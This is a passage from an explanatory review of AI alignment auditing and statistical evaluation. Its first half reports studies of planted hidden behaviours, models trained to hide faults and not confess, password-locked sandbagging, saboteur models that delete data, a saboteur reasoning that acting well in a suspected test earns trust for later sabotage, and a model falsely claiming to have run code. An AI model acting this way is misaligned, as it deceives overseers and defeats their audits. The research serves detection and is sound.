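People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so four teams provide only four results, but a language model can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent (a language model that uses tools and decides on its own next steps) that played the same game many times. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their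 findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Tools for examining the model's activations and searching its training data were key to winning, so an auditor who could see only the model's outputs would have been at a serious disadvantage in this game. However, the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, which may have made the agent look better than it is.

Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to read many suspicious conversations to pick out the real problems.

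AuditBench let researchers compare tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version invents citations about AI safety, another agrees with users who are wrong, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To plant a behaviour, they used either example conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. To prevent confessions, they trained the model either to imitate answers that kept the secret or to prefer such answers over confessions. The preference training made the models better at hiding their behaviours.

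The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one other tool.

| Added tool | Access it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Outputs | 58.0% |
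| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with a helper model | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper model | Outputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many different prompts for the tool. Without this help, the agent often used a tool badly or not at all. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports running Petri, a separate auditing agent, on 14 leading models. Petri's summaries helped the agent catch some behaviours it usually missed, but distracted it from others. With the summaries, the agent caught the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs,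 up from 17, but caught the model with strong views on animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

Access to activations helped less than one might expect from the earlier game. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned secrecy only by imitating secretive answers, the five tools that gave this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The agent sometimes failed to use a good clue. For example, in a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks, one tool revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

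The models' training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### False alarms

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this. Real auditors don't know whether a model has a hidden fault, so they also need to recognise a sound one. The UK AI Security Institute tested both skills in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. In the game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the team could give them harmless oddities, such as using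 too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three sound models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two models correctly, the same number as if it had labelled all five as sandbaggers without testing them.

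Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove sandbagging but are more cautious about using it for detection.

Anthropic's test of its own audits went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. A human researcher, who wasn't told which models were which, then had two hours to judge the results and classified all five models correctly.

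Tossing a coin for each model would produce five right answers about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the auditor worked for Anthropic and performs the same role in its real audits, so the test measures how well his method works, not whether an outside auditor with less access would have succeeded. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they were doing.

On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteur models. It had scored most of the incriminating conversations correctly, but it left them out of its overall summary, and averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

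### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

These detection rates are for faults that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning changes a small part of a model in ways that can be easy to interpret, while a natural fault may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that further training may restore a model's abilities more easily if the model was trained to show them only when given a password than if it underperforms for reasons researchers did not train into it.

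Planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained the underperformance in directly, so their sandbagging models did not have to reason about it in text that an auditor could read. They argue that this fairly imitates what a dishonest developer would do, though perhaps not how a fault would arise by accident. Anthropic's researchers defend planted faults by arguing that one can measure how much an audit misses only if one knows what there was to find. The AuditBench team varies the training methods and remains uncertain about which of them best resembles a natural fault. The gap between 22.2% and 51.3% supports that approach, and it means that no single figure from these experiments can serve as the detection rate for real audits.

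A better reply is to test a method on natural faults as well. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do this with a method that trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has a hidden tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily than one that does not. After training a fraction *p* of the parameters, they calculate

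*R* = (score with fraction *p*) / (score with all parameters)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

Researchers planted five behaviours in models, each appearing only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from sound ones, but training 5% of the parameters could, even without the phrase that triggers the behaviour.

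The natural example was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Other researchers had discovered these false claims through a large search for unusual prompts. The same search found no prompts that made the model produce angry outbursts or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code, 0.00 for angry outbursts and 0.00 for recommending hard drugs.

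This is encouraging, but Kane and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before writing hundreds of examples of it. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

None of these experiments tests for errors that expert reviewers share with a model, such as a plausible but false claim about a drug.

### Models that recognise a test

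An audit can predict how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the audit, and a model that recognises a test may not. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction, because a model may behave well when it detects a test, or badly when it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

In a test conversation, an employee pressed one of Anthropic's saboteur models to release another model without authorisation. Before refusing, the saboteur considered in its private reasoning whether the situation was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust that it could use for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the answer would have counted it as good behaviour.

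It is less clear whether recognising a test generally changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested. This changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Because the researchers changed the thoughts directly, this is good evidence that the thoughts affected behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

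Counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested is a poor way to measure whether it recognizes tests. The UK AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When testers asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for the older model and 45.5% for the newer one. But the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who relied on unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

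The newest figures on how often models suspect they are being tested come from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes with continuous feedback. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

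If suspicion caused this difference, a test that made the model suspicious half the time would measure an unsafe rate of about 32% instead of 39%. But some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely, which would produce the same pattern. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing was probably the correct response, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

Access to a model's activations may help auditors when the model can recognise a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Auditors without such access may have to report that they cannot reach a conclusion. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

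### What a clean report establishes

A clean audit report covers only what the auditors checked. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The governor signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

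Such an audit must establish whether a developer follows required procedures, most of which concern catastrophic risks. The developer could therefore receive a clean report even if its model gives the same wrong tax advice to everyone who asks.

When auditors do look for faults in the model itself, the value of a clean report depends on how often their method finds faults and how often it raises false alarms. Let *p* be the probability of a fault before the audit, *s* the audit's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate. After a clean report, the probability of a fault is

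*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 20% of models have a certain type of fault and an audit has a 10% false alarm rate. If the audit detects 90% of such faults, a clean report lowers the probability that a model has one from 20% to about 3%. If it detects 58%, the probability falls only to 10%, and if it detects 22%, to 18%. If it flags faulty and sound models equally often, the probability stays at 20%.

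Auditors rarely know *s* and *f* for natural faults, but they can estimate both for planted faults by running a blind trial on a mix of altered and unaltered models. The trial should use the same tools and time limit as the real audit. A report without such a trial can still list what the auditors looked for, what access they had and which version they tested, since developers often change their models. The companies audited in Gender Shades did so within seven months.

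Auditors with access to real conversations can also estimate an upper limit on how common a fault is. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no example of a fault, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000. This assumes that they would recognise the fault every time. If they would notice it only one time in ten, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about one in 100.

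## How should a limited number of trusted labels be spent?

The limit of one in 1,000 for 3,000 clean conversations comes from a short calculation that works for any random sample with trusted labels. Each label may require an expert's time or a follow-up scan, so a developer who can get only 300 must choose which cases to label.

### Random samples and the rule of three

If a model is wrong on a fraction *p* of all cases, the probability that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

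(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, after 300 cases without an error. One error among the 300 raises this limit to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%. A developer who then corrects the model needs 300 new cases without an error to support a limit of 1%, because she has adjusted the model to the old ones.

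The rule also gives the number of labels needed to find an error. If a particular confident error affects 1% of cases, 300 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one example. But one example rarely reveals a pattern, and you need about 915 labels for a 95% chance of including at least five.

The limit applies to the average error rate over all cases. If a subgroup makes up 4% of the data, 300 random cases include only about 12 of its members, and finding no errors in those 12 is compatible with a subgroup error rate of up to 22%. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of this subgroup and right everywhere else. A random sample of 300 then has a 9% chance of containing no errors, and the usual result is two or three, which a developer might easily dismiss. Lowering the subgroup's own limit to 1% takes 300 error-free cases from the subgroup, which would require a random sample of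 about 7,500.

To look for confident errors, the developer can draw the random sample from only the model's most confident answers. Among 300 answers with 99% confidence, about three errors are expected, so ten would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Checking answers with 99.9% confidence takes about ten times as many labels.

### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, called strata, before anyone labels them, and takes a random sample from each. Let *W* be a group's share of all cases, *p* its error rate and *n* the number of labels spent on it. The overall error rate is the sum of *Wp* over the groups, and the squared standard error of its estimate is

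Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The earlier model is wrong on half of a subgroup that makes up 4% of the data and on 3.1% of everything else, for an overall error rate of 5%. The table shows three ways to divide 300 labels for this model, with approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

| Division of the labels | Labels in the subgroup | Margin for the overall error rate | Margin for the subgroup's error rate |
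|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 12 | ±2.5 | ±28 |
| Best for the overall rate | 32 | ±2.1 | ±17 |
| Half in each group | 150 | ±2.7 | ±8 |

The estimate of the overall error rate is most precise when each group gets labels in proportion to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *W* is the group's share of the data and *p* is its error rate. A small first sample can provide the rough guess at *p* that this requires. Splitting the labels equally makes the overall estimate slightly worse than random sampling does, but it measures the subgroup more than three times as precisely. An equal split is therefore a good choice for a developer who already suspects that the model makes systematic errors on the subgroup.

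Stratified sampling works only for groups that can be identified before labelling, such as patients from one hospital or photographs from one camera. A slice discovery method or the model's own confidence scores can also define the groups.

### Sampling where the model is unsure

Developers who collect training data often label the cases on which the model is least confident, because those labels tend to improve it the most. Choosing cases this way is risky in testing, because it finds many errors per label but hardly any confident errors.

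Suppose a model is confident about 9,000 of 10,000 cases and unsure about the other 1,000. It is wrong on 30% of the unsure cases and 2% of the confident ones, which makes 300 + 180 = 480 errors, or 4.8% overall. A developer who labels only 300 of the unsure cases will find about 90 errors, but none of the 180 among the confident cases. The 30% error rate she finds isn't the overall rate, and she can't work out the overall rate from it, because she would have got the same labels if the model had been wrong on 20% of the confident cases.

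The remedy is to give every case some chance of selection and to weight the results accordingly. If case *i* has probability *qᵢ* of entering the sample, each error found counts 1/*qᵢ* times:

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (error on case *i*)/*qᵢ*

where *N* is the number of cases and the sum covers those in the sample. Any case with an error enters the sum with probability *qᵢ* and then adds 1/*qᵢ*, so on average it contributes exactly 1. This fails only if *qᵢ* is zero, because then the case never contributes, whether or not the model is wrong on it.

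In the example, the developer might label 200 of the 1,000 unsure cases and 100 of the 9,000 confident ones. She would expect to find 60 errors among the labeled unsure cases, each counted 5 times, and 2 among the labeled confident ones, each counted 90 times. The estimated total is 300 + 180 = 480, which matches the true number of errors.

Jannik Kossen and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 and called it active testing. Their method updates the selection probabilities as labels arrive, and it can use a separate model to predict where the tested model's errors are. A separate model is useful because choosing what to label by the tested model's own confidence would direct labels away from its confident errors.

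The minimum probability must not be too small, or the estimate from the developer's one test could be far off. If she labels only 10 of the 9,000 confident cases, each error she finds among them counts as 900. In 82% of such tests, she would find no confident error and estimate an overall error rate of about 3%. In most of the others, she would find one and estimate about 12%. The estimates would still average 4.8% over many tests.

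Sampling unsure cases more heavily doesn't always improve the estimate of the overall error rate. With 200 unsure and 100 confident cases, the standard error is 1.3 points, slightly worse than the 1.2 points from 300 random cases. The best division is 80 unsure and 220 confident cases, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points. Most labels should go to the confident cases because there are nine times as many, so a small increase in their error rate adds many errors.

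### Prediction-powered inference

Often the aim is to estimate a quantity in the population, such as the share of patients with a disease, using a model that has already made predictions for a huge number of unlabelled cases. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines those predictions with a small labelled sample. For predictions *g* and true outcomes *y*,

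estimate = (average of *g* on the unlabelled cases) + (average of *y* − *g* on the labelled cases)

The second term measures the model's average systematic error and removes it.

Suppose the model predicts an average rate of 30% for 100,000 unlabelled patients. On 1,000 randomly chosen patients with labels, the true outcome exceeds the prediction by 4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The corrected estimate is 34%. The correction has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.4/√1,000, or 2.5 points. Averaging the 100,000 predictions adds almost no further uncertainty, since the margin of error for that average is at most about 0.3 points.

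A researcher who treated the predictions as real outcomes would report 30%, give or take 0.3 points. As with the large vaccine surveys, the interval would be narrow and exclude the true value.

The more closely the predictions follow the outcomes, the more they help. Using only the 1,000 labels would give a margin of 2.9 points, so the predictions help about as much as 400 extra labels would here. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin would be 1.3 points, and matching it without the model would take more than 5,000 labels. If the standard deviation were above 0.47, the predictions would add more noise than they remove, and the researcher would do better without them.

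The correction also tests for systematic error. Here it is 4 points with a margin of 2.5, so the model's predictions are very probably too low on average. A correction near zero would be less informative, because errors in different groups can cancel, as they did for the young and older patients earlier. To expose such errors, the researcher has to calculate a correction for each group, which requires enough labels from each.

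The method fails if the labelled cases come from a different population. Suppose the 1,000 labels are from one hospital, where the model predicts 4 points too low, and the 100,000 patients are from another, where it predicts 4 points too high. The true rate is then 26%, but the correction raises the estimate from 30% to 34%. The same can happen within one hospital if doctors order the confirming test only for patients who look ill. The weights from active testing can correct for this if the hospital knows each patient's probability of getting the test and that probability is never zero.

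Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If they overstate the rate of disease by 3 points, the corrected estimate does too, and its margin of error does not widen.

### Training a second model to predict errors

The methods so far estimate averages, but a user also wants to know whether to trust the answer about a particular case. Labelled cases can also be used to train a second model to predict where the first one is wrong.

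An early version of this idea is direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, the method in which Lahlou and colleagues train a second model on observed errors. It has three steps:

1. Run the finished model on labelled cases that it did not train on, and record the squared error on each.
2. Train a second model to predict this error from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise in the outcome. What remains is an estimate of the error that more knowledge could remove.

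The cases in the first step must be new to the model, because its errors on its own training data are usually too small.

In the earlier example, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 and the network had a bias of 4, but its uncertainty estimate counted all of the error as noise. The second model would learn to predict a squared error of 25 in that region, which alone doesn't separate noise from bias. But if a laboratory can measure the same input several times, the variance of the measurements will be about 9, leaving 16 for the squared bias. When measurements can't be repeated, Lahlou and colleagues suggest using the whole predicted error as a cautious estimate.

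When labels arrive in rounds, the developer can use each one twice, first to record the current model's error on the new case and then as training data. The recorded errors therefore come from older versions of the model, which were trained on less data. To account for this, the second model, which estimates the error, also receives information such as how many similar cases the training data contained and how much the predictions of several models differ. In Lahlou and colleagues' tests, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

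In one test, an image classifier trained on ten categories of everyday photographs was shown pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those categories. A second model estimated the classifier's errors, having learned from its errors on categories temporarily withheld from training. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual errors, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.93 at separating unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. The second model's advantage was therefore small in this test, and it depended on training with categories that were unfamiliar in a similar way.

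### Audited conformal prediction

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee to this approach. The method starts with an old classifier and a small set of labelled cases from the population where it is now used. Half of the labels train an audit model to predict the probability that the classifier is right about a case. This model can use the input, the classifier's confidence and the distance from the old training data. The other half set the thresholds for conformal prediction.

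One version of the method replaces the classifier's probabilities with the audit model's. Suppose the classifier predicts "tumour" with 99% confidence, but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that this prediction is right. The new probabilities are 60% for a tumour and 40% for healthy tissue, so the prediction set is more likely to include both. Another version keeps the classifier's probabilities but groups cases by the audit model's score and sets the thresholds so that coverage is at least 90% in every group.

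The guarantee of 90% coverage on average holds even if the audit model is useless, provided that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same population. The grouped version also guarantees 90% for cases that the audit model rates as unreliable. For cases that really are unreliable, the guarantee is weaker. If *u* is their share of all cases and *d* the share of all cases that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the line, coverage is at least

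90% − 1.1 × *d*/*u*

With *u* = 10% and *d* = 2%, this is only 68%. Confident errors that the audit model fails to recognise are part of *d*, so a small group of them can have very low coverage.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with ordinary conformal prediction and with retraining, which uses half of the new labels to train a new network from scratch. The table shows results with 500 labels. The tissue images come from two hospitals, and the classifier had seen images from only one. The photographs include some with artificially altered contrast. In each cell, the first figure is the coverage for the least reliable cases, and the second is the average number of labels in a prediction set across all cases.

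| Method | Simulated data, 5 classes | Tissue images, 2 classes | Photographs, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 45% / 1.2 | 20% / 1.04 | 44% / 1.9 |
| Retrained network | 70% / 2.6 | 89% / 1.25 | 80% / 7.3 |
| Audit model's probabilities | 78% / 1.8 | 79% / 1.05 | 86% / 3.7 |
| Groups by audit score | 85% / 2.0 | 84% / 1.09 | 77% / 3.1 |

All four methods had about 90% coverage on average, so average coverage did not reveal the failure of ordinary conformal prediction. Both versions with an audit model covered far more of the unreliable cases without making the prediction sets much larger, except on the photographs.

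Retraining compares better with the audit model than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In the simulated data, the labels of the unreliable cases were random, so a new network could learn nothing from them, but the tissue images did contain something to learn. On the least reliable images, the retrained network's sets had 89% coverage with an average of 1.36 labels, while grouping by audit score gave 84% coverage with an average of 1.82. There were only two classes, so most of the sets grouped by audit score contained both. The audit model can show a doctor that the classifier's answer is doubtful, but the retrained network more often identified the right answer. The retrained network's sets were larger overall because its predictions were less certain on the easy cases. Continuing to train the old network on the new labels might avoid this, and would be a harder test for the audit model.

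An audit model also needs examples of errors. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, 200 random labels contain about ten errors, and only half of these can be used to train the audit model. On the tissue images, grouping by audit score covered 75% of the least reliable cases with 200 labels and 86% with 1,000.

Choosing between the methods also uses labels. An adaptive version divides 1,000 labels into 500 for training both the audit model and a new network, 125 for choosing between the methods, and 375 for setting the final thresholds. To choose, it compares the methods' coverage on the cases that the audit model flags as unreliable. If the audit model flags 10% of cases, that comparison uses about 12 of the 125 labels.

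### How many labels a guarantee for every class needs

A guarantee for each class separately is harder to provide than one for a few groups. After an arbitrary shift, no method can provide it and keep its sets useful without new labels, so Han and colleagues calculated how many labels are needed.

Their method gives every labelled case a mismatch score for its true class and uses one of the highest scores in each class as that class's threshold. If all *m* labelled cases from a class happen to score in the lowest 90% for that class, even the highest of their scores is too low a threshold. This has probability 0.9ᵐ, so by the same reasoning as the rule of three, 29 labels bring the probability below 5% for one class.

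With *K* classes, the 5% has to cover a mistake in any of them. The method also reserves half of it for thresholds that are too high, so it requires

0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/(2*K*)

For 60 classes, the method takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. For 345 classes, it takes 91 per class, or about 31,400 in total. If a class has fewer labels than this, the method includes that class in every set.

The minimum number of labels gives usable thresholds, but they produce large prediction sets. Han and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 60 human activities, performed by people who were not in the old data. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class thresholds, which carry no guarantee for all classes at once. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

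More precision requires many more labels. Guaranteeing that each of the 60 classes has coverage between 90% and 95% would take roughly 1,250 labels per class by the same method, or 75,000 in total. Halving the width of that range roughly quadruples the number. Han and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of labels per class, no other way of setting the thresholds can improve on this rate of growth in general, although another method could reduce the number of labels by a constant factor.

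A few new labels can be worse than many old ones. In the same recordings, ordinary thresholds based on 19 new labels per class covered 76% of cases on average in the six worst classes, with about 7 activities per set. Thresholds based on the old labels covered 79%, with fewer than 5 activities per set. The new labels did better once there were about 42 per class, or 2,520 in total. Old labels have this advantage only under a mild shift like this one, since the old thresholds failed when the model moved to another collection of recordings.

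These counts also apply only if the developer can obtain the same number of cases from every class. If cases are drawn at random for labeling and the rarest class makes up 0.1% of them, collecting 74 examples of that class takes about 74,000 labels. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues drew about 31,400 random cases, enough for 91 per class if all classes were equally common. When the most common classes were ten times as common as the rarest, 59% of the classes had too few cases.

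Stratified sampling can't fully solve this, because nobody knows that a video shows a fall until someone has labelled it. The developer could label mainly the videos that the model classifies as falls, but if the model recognises 80% of falls and all 74 examples come from those, the threshold will suit only those. The developer also needs to sample the other videos with some minimum probability, so many of the labels will go to videos of people sitting down.
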